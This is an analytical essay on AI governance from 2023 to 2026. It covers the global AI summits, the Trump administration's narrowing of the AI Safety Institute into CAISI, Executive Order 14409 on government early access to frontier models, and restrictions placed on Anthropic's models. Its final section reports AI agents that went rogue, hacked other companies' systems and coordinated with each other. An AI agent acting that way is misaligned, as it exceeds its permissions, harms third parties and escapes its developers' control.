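A year later, the United States did sign the New Delhi declaration. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists the USA among 89 endorsers, two of which are the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gives 86 countries and two organisations, and the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar (2026) later gave a combined total of 91. Late endorsements would explain the difference.

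The declaration's terms were easy to accept. Governments mostly "take note" of its projects and do not promise to join them. The projects include a charter on spreading AI more widely, a collection of tools for trustworthy AI, and guides to retraining workers and saving energy. Daily Sabah found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

The wording had changed a great deal since Bletchley. The counts below leave out the titles of the declarations and the lists of signatories.

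| Declaration | Words beginning with "safe" | Words beginning with "risk" | "Voluntary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The Bletchley text is the longest, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. As an example of the change, the signatories at Bletchley found it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "potential risks", whereas those in New Delhi said it "remains important" to deepen their understanding of "potential security aspects".

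This kind of count can exaggerate the change, as Schiff's keywords can. The New Delhi endorsers called for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", and making a system robust might take much the same engineering work as making it safe. But they did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control in their declaration, or use a synonym for either.

The New Delhi declaration also omits "governance", as well as "inclusive" and "sustainable", to which the Americans had reportedly objected in Paris. The Paris participants had supported a new UN dialogue on AI governance, and the New Delhi declaration has no equivalent. These omissions are a plausible explanation for the American change of mind, but it is unclear from the text whether US negotiators asked for them. India may have left the words out for its own reasons, or to attract as many countries as possible.

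The day before India announced the endorsements, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the American delegation's position: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He welcomed the summits' progression from safety to action to impact, but suspected that the new names were mostly "cosmetic" and complained that international forums still maintained "a general atmosphere of fear".

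He gave three reasons why safety and "speculative risks" should not dominate policy. He argued that such a focus weakens competition and protects established companies, shuts developing countries out of the AI economy, and gives governments an excuse to centralise control, so that measures meant to prevent danger make tyranny more likely. He cited nuclear power as a warning because he thought fear had kept it from delivering abundance.

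The second reason had a receptive audience. Brookings attributes the international turn towards spreading AI partly to countries that want its benefits and fear being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not meet their needs. But Kratsios said the two additional barriers for developing countries were lack of money and lack of technical skill. Neither barrier involves safety rules, and his remedies were finance for American exports and a programme to send technical volunteers abroad.

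Kratsios also accepted part of the case for safeguards. He called public trust one of the two main limits on the use of AI in the United States, and wanted laws to protect children, workers and intellectual property. The initiatives he announced included one to develop secure standards for AI agents, which Brookings says is housed at CAISI. Raimondo had also presented safety as a way to encourage adoption, but her department, unlike Kratsios, had treated catastrophic risk as a separate reason for government work.

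Brookings concludes that the endorsement may show some American openness to voluntary cooperation, despite the administration's opposition to binding rules and new international bodies. That seems right, but China's example suggests that signing required little of a country. China endorsed the declaration despite being "all but absent" from the summit, which TIME notes fell in the week of Chinese New Year.

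Companies made a separate set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The name replaced the "Safety" of the Seoul commitments with "Impact". According to TIME, they did not overtly mention previous summits' efforts at coordination. Companies that had promised in Seoul not to release intolerably dangerous models had not withdrawn that promise, but nobody in New Delhi used the new commitments to ask whether they had kept it.

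The Geneva summit may restore a little of the older vocabulary. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the two priorities as prosperity and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Officials told ThePrint that the Swiss chose the plain title Geneva AI Summit to suggest inclusivity and neutrality. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

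### Did the summits create the frame or display it?

The summits could have helped the safety frame by producing institutions and promises that would not otherwise have existed, or by giving politicians an occasion to announce what they were already doing. Schiff's remark about the summits is consistent with either explanation.

Bengio's report, the network of institutes and the Seoul commitments are the results most plausibly due to the summits. Governments or companies could have agreed to each of them elsewhere, but the summits provided the occasion, the participants and a deadline. The deadlines probably mattered. The British government told Parliament that, before Bletchley, it had encouraged leading developers to publish their safety policies, and the Seoul commitments set the Paris summit as the date for the next round. A company that missed that date would have had to explain itself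 to the governments attending.

American policy fits the second description better. By the time Biden's officials reached Bletchley, the companies had made their White House commitments, Blumenthal and Hawley had published their framework, and the executive order was in force. The institute is harder to classify. The administration didn't need a summit to create it, since NIST already had the legal powers. But Raimondo announced it at Bletchley, which suggests that the summit affected the timing of the announcement and possibly its ambition. Commerce Department drafts from the preceding weeks could show whether officials had planned a separate institute before Britain announced its own.

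Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is more pessimistic, arguing that international coordination shrinks to "toothless declarations of principle" when countries believe they are racing for AI supremacy. The New Delhi declaration, which uses "voluntary" ten times, fits that description. But the Bletchley Declaration was not binding either, and it led to a scientific report and shared testing, so weak legal terms do not always prevent useful work. Abiri's explanation also leaves out the hosts, France and India, which had their own reasons to want a summit about industry, public services or access to technology, whatever Washington and Beijing were doing.

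The summits made the phrase "AI safety" familiar even to people who disliked it. In Paris, Vice President Vance referred to it as the title of an earlier conference and could expect the delegates, including governments that had adopted the phrase, to know what he was rejecting. Kratsios described the history of the summits as a welcome move away from it. By 2025 "AI safety" was a recognised name for a position, but politicians did not have to use it to keep their credibility. A year after Vance's speech, most of the governments that had adopted the phrase signed a declaration that left it out.

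## What changed when the Trump administration dropped the word "safety"?

In its first 14 months, the second Trump administration ended Biden's reporting requirement for developers of the largest AI models, cut fairness and privacy from the AI institute's tasks, and set out to block state AI laws. It also kept the institute open and told it to go on testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons.

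### Two orders in one week

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, together with 77 other orders and memoranda from Biden's presidency. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists the AI order between one on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump opened with complaints about diversity programmes, the border and "climate extremism", but did not mention AI there, so he revoked the AI order without arguing against AI safety.

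The Commerce Department was no longer under instructions to collect test results from developers. Biden had used the Defense Production Act to demand those results, and the act stayed in force, so a later president could try to use it again. Trump also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums, including the October 2024 one on AI.

Trump gave his reasons three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). He called existing AI policies barriers to innovation and wanted AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Its only word beginning with "safe" is in the title of Biden's order, which it cites.

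Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions. Because the policy included national security, an agency could cite it to defend testing AI models for weapons knowledge. Work on algorithmic discrimination was harder to defend, since a hostile reviewer could call it a social agenda. Trump also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

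### New terms for researchers

The next change affected outside researchers. In early March, NIST sent members of the institute's consortium a new research agreement. According to a WIRED report, reprinted by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and added a request to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The end of that phrase closely follows Trump's January order.

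NIST also removed references to tools for authenticating content, tracking where it came from and labelling AI-generated material. The trade magazine B&T noted that the earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to find and fix model biases related to gender, race, age or wealth.

Press accounts differ on how far NIST went. Biometric Update, which covers the identification industry, described an instruction to remove all references to the three terms from researchers' objectives. WIRED described a narrower change to a list of expected skills, which would not have forbidden anyone to study how models fail. But NIST grouped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" together as unwanted terms, although many researchers regard them as separate fields. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported that by April, Trump's directive on ideological bias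 had begun to reach government scientists and their public partners.

### The institute's tasks before and after

The institute's future was uncertain that winter. In February, Fortune (2025) considered whether the administration would gut it, but pointed out that this would not fit well with Howard Lutnick's comments. At his confirmation hearing, the new Secretary of Commerce had praised NIST's scientists and their work on AI.

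Lutnick kept the institute but announced on 3 June that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out its new tasks. The institute's original tasks are in the department's *At the Direction of President Biden* and in Akin Gump's summary of that announcement. *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), from ANSI, which coordinates American technical standards, gives the range of risks the old institute covered. The "before" column also draws on the institute's later agreements, its taskforce and Biden's October 2024 memorandum.

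| Task | Before, 2023–24 | After, June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Narrowed |
| Guidelines and standards | Safety, security and testing | Security, plus help with voluntary industry standards | Narrowed |
| Testing models | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; unclassified tests | Kept |
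| Contact with AI companies | Government's main contact for voluntary safety testing | Industry's "primary point of contact" for testing and joint research | Kept |
| Work with security agencies | A taskforce with defence, energy and homeland security staff | Joint work with the same departments and the intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Authenticating AI-generated content | Included | Not listed | Dropped |
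| Algorithmic discrimination | Included | Not listed | Dropped |
| Privacy | Included | Not listed | Dropped |
| Work abroad | A scientific network of safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments; US dominance of AI standards | New purpose |
| Adversaries' AI systems | Not listed | Testing their abilities and looking for backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
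| International AI competition | Not listed | Assessing its state and the adoption of foreign systems | Added |

The three tasks Lutnick left out belong to the ethics frame, and the two he added belong largely to the competition frame. Testing, the central remedy of the safety frame, stayed on the list. However, a task missing from the second list may have continued quietly, and a listed one may have received little money.

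The biggest loss for the safety frame is in the first row. "Demonstrable risks" to national security covers less than "public safety", which could cover a model that harms people by malfunctioning, with no foreign enemy or criminal involved. The word "demonstrable" favours dangers that a test can already show, such as a model finding a software flaw, over predictions about what future models might do. This is a sensible rule for spending a small budget, but it gives less weight to loss of control, which many safety researchers want to prepare for before anyone can demonstrate it. However, Lutnick wrote "such as" before his three examples, so CAISI could add others.

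The institute's purpose abroad also changed substantially. In May 2024, Gina Raimondo wanted it to help launch a global scientific network for AI safety, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Secretary Releases AI Safety Strategy, Announces Plan for Global Cooperation* (2024). Lutnick gave the same office the job of defending American technology against other countries' rules.

Reactions to the renaming depended on which part of the mandate people cared about. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A critic in Tech Policy Press thought that CAISI was "cleaving off values altogether" in pursuit of innovation. Both reactions are consistent with the table, which shows that CAISI kept the model tests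 but dropped the work on discrimination.

### Was safety a cover for censorship?

Lutnick justified the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He named national security as the pretext, although people often summarise the administration's complaint as being about "safety". National security was also the one part of the old mandate that he was keeping, and he promised that commercial systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion article published the next day, called this language "somewhat contradictory".

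Lutnick gave no example of censorship by the institute. The administration's case is easier to assess by separating censorship from regulation.

To support the charge of censorship, officials could point to how much "safety" had come to include. Biden's definition of red-teaming covered discriminatory outputs as well as dangerous ones, and NIST had asked its research partners to correct social biases. Someone has to decide which outputs count as biased, and conservatives had reason to worry about who that would be. But the institute's main published work before 2025 was about misuse, biology, cyberattacks and software. Labelling an image as AI-generated also doesn't stop anyone from publishing it. If officials objected only to the work on bias, they could have removed that work and kept "AI safety" in the research agreement.

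The accusation of regulating AI fits Biden's order better than it fits the institute, which could not limit innovators because companies were free to ignore it. But voluntary guidance can become harder to ignore if lawmakers build on it. *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), by R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, describes a heated debate in the previous Congress over whether to give the institute regulatory powers. Several leading bills would also have encouraged companies to follow NIST's advice or disclose whether they did. R Street argued that Congress might find it easier to endorse the institute now that its job was "promoting rather than restricting AI".

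Some companies had changed their position too. Altman, who had asked senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, told them two years later that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". R Street attributes this partly to the White House's new attitude. After Vance attacked regulation in his Paris speech, executives who needed the administration's goodwill had little to gain by asking for new rules. Altman's reversal shows that the political incentives had changed, but it is weak evidence that licensing was a bad idea.

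The administration also made its own judgements about what AI systems should say. In July 2025, Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The government may choose what it buys, and companies can still sell different models to everyone else. But an official has to decide what counts as neutral, a kind of power the administration had objected to when others held it.

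### The AI Action Plan

On the same day, 23 July, the White House published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which Trump had requested in January. Most of the plan is about innovation, infrastructure and competition. It describes Biden's order as having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", a milder charge than having created one. It also directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework.

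The phrase "AI safety" does not appear in the plan, yet several of its recommendations would fit comfortably in a safety programme:

- CAISI would evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Agencies would recruit leading AI researchers to do the work.
- The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, would lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (working out why a model does what it does), control and resistance to attack.
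- NIST and CAISI would help to add AI failures to plans for responding to cyber incidents.
- Every institution with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers that screen orders and customers. The government would enforce this requirement and would no longer rely on promises.

The second of these is the hardest to describe as security in the narrow sense, because the concern applies even if no enemy is involved. The White House acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. But it gave a practical reason for solving the problem, which was that the armed forces can't use AI to its "fullest potential" where lives are at stake if they can't predict what it will do.

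Anyone who wants federal research money must follow the screening rule. It applies to laboratories, not AI companies, so the administration could act against engineered diseases without regulating AI developers.

The plan also uses competition to justify safety testing. According to the plan, American models were the most advanced, so their dangers were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon possess. By this reasoning, a country that wants to win the race has to know what its own models can do.

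Raimondo's argument that safety encourages adoption also returned. The White House listed distrust and a lack of "risk mitigation standards" among the reasons hospitals and other large organisations were slow to use AI.

All of these were recommendations, and the plan contains no new duty for frontier developers to submit a model for testing.

### Stopping the states

The administration next turned to state governments. In July the White House had proposed steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, while respecting their right to pass "prudent laws". By December it was preparing to sue them. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is Executive Order 14365 of 11 December, works in several steps:

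1. The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.
2. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and identify those that the task force should consider challenging.
3. States with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed. Agencies would also consider making other grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws.
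4. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national reporting standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state rules.
5. Trump's advisers would draft a law for Congress that preempts, or displaces, state AI laws that conflict with the policy.

Trump gave three reasons: fifty different sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for new companies; some states regulate conduct beyond their borders; and some states force companies to put "ideological bias" into their models. For the last, he cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results".

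The order turns this complaint about bias into a legal theory. Federal law forbids companies from deceiving consumers. Under the order's theory, a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful outputs is making it deceive its customers, so the federal law overrides the state one. Trump told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when this would apply. The theory is most plausible for a law that makes a chatbot misstate a fact, and less convincing for a law on hiring or lending, where the output is often a score or a recommendation and people can reasonably disagree about which one is "truthful".

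The order does not mention catastrophic risk, either as a danger or as a reason for states to legislate. "Safety" appears only in "child safety protections", one of the subjects that the advisers' draft law had to leave to the states. The Commerce Department also had to list state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. Disclosure is one of the main remedies in the safety frame, so a law requiring companies to publish their safety tests could be a target even if it had nothing to do with discrimination.

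Only a court ruling or an act of Congress can cancel a state law; an executive order can't. Congress had already failed at least twice to pass a moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as Georgetown's CSET notes. On 20 March 2026 the White House (2026) therefore sent Congress a National Policy Framework, which contains non-binding proposals for legislation. The proposals would bar states from regulating AI development, because of its "key foreign policy and national security implications", and from punishing a developer when somebody else uses its model to break the law.

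The framework's one federal proposal about frontier models appears in a section on American communities, between proposals on scams against the elderly and grants for small businesses. Under the framework, Congress would make sure that national-security agencies have enough technical skill to understand what frontier models can do and to plan for any concerns, but would not create a new body to make rules for AI. CSET concludes that frontier risks "are not a major focus", and suspects that the administration wants Congress to stop the states from regulating development and then leave it unregulated.

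There is a fair case for national rules, because a model built in California is used in every state and state legislatures have no access to classified knowledge about weapons. But these are reasons to replace state rules with a federal one, and the White House did not propose one for frontier models. It was willing to regulate elsewhere, asking Congress in the framework to require AI services used by children to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm.

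The Trump administration repeated the censorship complaint in a proposal that could constrain its own officials. It asked Congress to stop the government from pressing AI companies to change content for "partisan or ideological" reasons, and to give people a way to seek redress if officials try. CSET reads this as a possible attempt to protect the administration's policy from its successors.

### Defeated, or narrowed to security?

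As the table shows, the administration kept the testing agreements and the work with weapons experts, and asked for research on controlling AI systems. An administration that rejected the whole idea of dangerous AI would be unlikely to have done these things. This makes it harder to argue that the administration defeated the safety frame during these 14 months. The best evidence for that reading is the end of Biden's reporting duty and the campaign against state laws.

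The other reading is that the safety frame survived under a new name but narrowed to security. A July 2026 analysis by the Congressional Research Service partly supports this, noting an "apparent shift in focus" from AI safety to AI security. Its example of safety is making AI systems share human values, and its example of security is protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

Those examples don't quite match CAISI's job, because "security" in its mandate mostly means national security. Testing whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon protects the public from the model's user, rather than protecting the model from attack. Much of what the mandate calls security was called safety in 2023. The narrowing was already under way in Biden's last year.

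Narrowing also does not explain the two added rows or the new purpose abroad, because watching the state of the AI race and opposing foreign regulation are not narrower forms of testing for harm. More exactly, the table indicates that the institute lost its ethics tasks and its concern with public safety in general, kept its tests for misuse, and took on work for the competition frame.

The security framing had a place in CAISI's mandate and in the Action Plan from the summer of 2025, but if Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, is right, it had little influence on the White House until a company produced a model that alarmed it. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Bullock praised the section on testing frontier models but warned that the plan's value would depend on how officials carried it out. A year later, in *Congress Should Do Something*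 (2026), he wrote that the administration had spent months dismissing national-security concerns about AI, and had engaged with the subject mainly by trying to preempt state safety laws. He dates the change in the administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

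## Why did the White House ask for early access to AI models in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model's hacking ability alarmed the White House, and in June President Trump invited AI companies to let the government examine such models before giving them to such partners. He had spent the previous year removing requirements on AI developers, and he kept this request voluntary. But that summer his administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model and delayed one of OpenAI's.

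### A danger that officials could check

Attackers can use an unnoticed software flaw to break in unless the software's owners find and repair it first. Frontier models could now find long-overlooked flaws in crucial systems, and criminals or foreign governments might soon use them to do so. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos so that its partners could strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available.

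The administration had said it would take this kind of danger seriously. When Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, he directed it towards "demonstrable risks" to national security. An engineer can test whether a reported flaw is real, so the White House could respond to Mythos without accepting the broader warnings that Kratsios had called "speculative" in New Delhi.

The Commerce Department acted first. On 5 May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. The new agreements added three leading developers, but the 2025 AI Action Plan had already given CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national-security risks. Axios therefore overstated the change when it called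 the agreements a sharp break from the White House's approach of putting rapid innovation first in order to beat China.

Transformer reports that before the end of May the department removed the section of its website that described the agreements and gave no explanation. But two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing models.

### The postponed order

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) says several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected to it. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June.

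The main change was a shorter period for government review. The draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release, and the final order reduced this to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would delay their products.

*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The accounts are compatible if the review's length was one of the few differences, or if the leaked draft already included the shorter review. Either way, the companies seem to have won a shorter review without changing the basic design.

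### How Executive Order 14409 works

The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process for frontier models:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
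3. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, with protections for confidential information and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop the tests and design the framework. Companies don't have to take part.

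Under Biden's order, a developer could estimate for itself whether a model had crossed the computing threshold, but it can't do that with a classified test of ability, so it has to ask the government. Keeping the test secret stops developers from training models on its questions and attackers from learning which abilities officials fear most.

But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. A second check would take time, though, and 30 days is already short.

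The definition covers only cyber capabilities. A model that evaded human control or could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good enough at cyber tasks. The order contains no word beginning with "safe".

Trump also specified that nothing in the frontier models section of his instructions authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't use that section to require a licence, though this doesn't prevent them from restricting a model under a different law.

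### Thirty days before what?

Under the order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the date on which they plan to share it with "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner. Many summaries instead say that the government gets access 30 days before a model's public release, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) and EDUCAUSE's summary.

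Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 November. Under the order, the government's access could begin on 2 August. If the 30 days ran before the public release instead, access would begin on 2 October, a month after the banks and power companies received the model.

The Congressional Research Service says that the 30-day window comes before release to trusted partners, and later that the review gives agencies time to examine models before public release. Both statements are true if partners get the model before the public does, as they did with Mythos, but the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners.

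The order doesn't specify when the window should begin if a developer has no trusted partners and releases a model straight to the public. It also sets a maximum length for the window but no minimum, so a company could offer two days' access and still comply. When the American and British institutes tested models in 2024, they warned that they had too little time to find everything the models could do.

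### What the government wanted the models for

Early access serves purposes besides testing. Trump told CISA to help federal agencies, states and critical infrastructure operators obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order's examples of such operators are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which rarely have large security teams.

Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. It would coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm which are real and decide which to repair first. This is a sensible response to a model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them. But he provided no new money for the clearinghouse, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service.

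The order also requires the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents". This targets the person behind the agent, so it does little about an agent that breaks into a computer without anyone intending it to.

On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), on the government's own use of AI for national security. The Congressional Research Service says the memorandum directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". It also calls for the government to work with companies to protect data centres and advanced AI.

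A government could want all this without much interest in AI safety, because a model that finds flaws in American software can also find them in an adversary's. But NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure that the systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The last two words show that the administration was concerned about whether AI systems would obey their users, at least in the military and intelligence agencies.

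### Comparison with Biden's order

The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Executive Order 14110, which he had revoked on his first day back in office. The table compares the two orders' provisions on frontier models.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What developers do | Report to the government, as a duty | Offer access, if they choose |
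| Models covered | At first, mainly those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those above a classified level of cyber ability |
| Dangers in the definition | Weapons, cyberattacks, evading human control | Cyberattacks |
| What officials receive | Training plans, security measures and the company's test results | The model itself |
| Lead agencies | Commerce Department | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
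| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Trump's order is narrower than Biden's reporting requirement and companies can ignore it, but officials who receive a model can test it themselves instead of relying on the company's report. Biden's administration got that kind of access through the AI Safety Institute's voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Those agreements are a closer precedent for Trump's framework than the reporting requirement is.

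One weakness of a voluntary system is that companies may stay out of it. The Congressional Research Service adds that the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review too short to reveal important risks. It also warns that storing files on advanced models and software flaws would make federal computers more attractive to attackers.

### The models the government held back

The administration used compulsory powers within weeks of signing a voluntary order. According to Transformer, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and later delayed, then approved, OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Export controls normally limit who can receive a technology abroad, but in this case the Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

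This was a much stronger intervention than anything Biden's order had allowed. Trump had promised not to create a licence, but keeping a company's model offline until officials relent might have much the same effect. The law firm Ropes & Gray had already anticipated some pressure of this kind in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which called the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. After the restrictions on Anthropic, a developer deciding whether to volunteer had reason to consider what might happen if it refused.

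CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Yet Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence. The Commerce Department formally made the decision, but Transformer attributes it to a "war of influence" among people with access to the president. They included his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

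If Transformer is right, the president's advisers had adopted the safety frame and accepted that a model could be too dangerous to leave on sale. By its account, they decided which model was too dangerous without requiring a test result, and the office responsible for measuring the danger remained peripheral.

### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline, but did not say what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff met companies the next day to explain it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended.

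Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration had no plans to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Companies without an invitation therefore didn't know the rules. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The order makes the cyber tests classified, but it doesn't require officials to publish the rest of the framework or to keep it secret.

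The White House declined to comment to Axios. One possible justification for secrecy is that companies will share more about unreleased products if the terms stay private. However, Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could publish its definitions and general criteria while keeping dangerous technical details secret. An outside evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a company's claims. If nobody can see how the evaluators reached their opinion, people may suspect favouritism when a model is approved and a political grudge when one is blocked. The restrictions on Anthropic invited suspicion of a political grudge.

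Secrecy also favours large companies, since they can prepare for a review whose terms their competitors have never read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Vance had made a similar argument in Paris, saying that AI restrictions protect established firms from smaller rivals.

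Open-source models are also a hard case for the order's design. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and neither the developer nor the government can take them back. Axios reported that the August meetings covered open-source models, but its sources did not say what officials had proposed.

CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

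### Runaway agents and a one-page accord

Over the summer a different danger attracted attention. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. OpenAI said autonomous agents had coordinated during an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By 10 September Anthropic had disclosed what CBS News called the fourth hacking incident of its kind.

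Executive Order 14409 did not suit these cases well. The concern over Mythos was that someone might use a capable model for an attack, but these agents had attacked systems without a criminal's instructions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "loss of control" and called for companies to pace the development of new models. Altman and Elon Musk supported him, but Trump blamed "negative forces" for such concerns and repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

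Agents are also harder to test than chatbots. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that if an agent were asked to book a flight, older methods would check only whether it had booked the correct one. An agent could pass this check despite making a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that there was still no standard way to do this.

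On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the one-page accord commits the companies to monitoring models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and use, and to having an internal team make sure the controls work. It also commits them to oversight by outside auditors and company boards.

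The companies also promised to keep their tools from hacking or getting into technical systems "in unintended ways". This promise concerns loss of control, a subject the president had dismissed before he signed the accord. The June order has no provision about models acting against their developers' intentions. The accord is therefore some evidence that the administration, or at least the companies, had begun to see dangers in AI beyond deliberate misuse.

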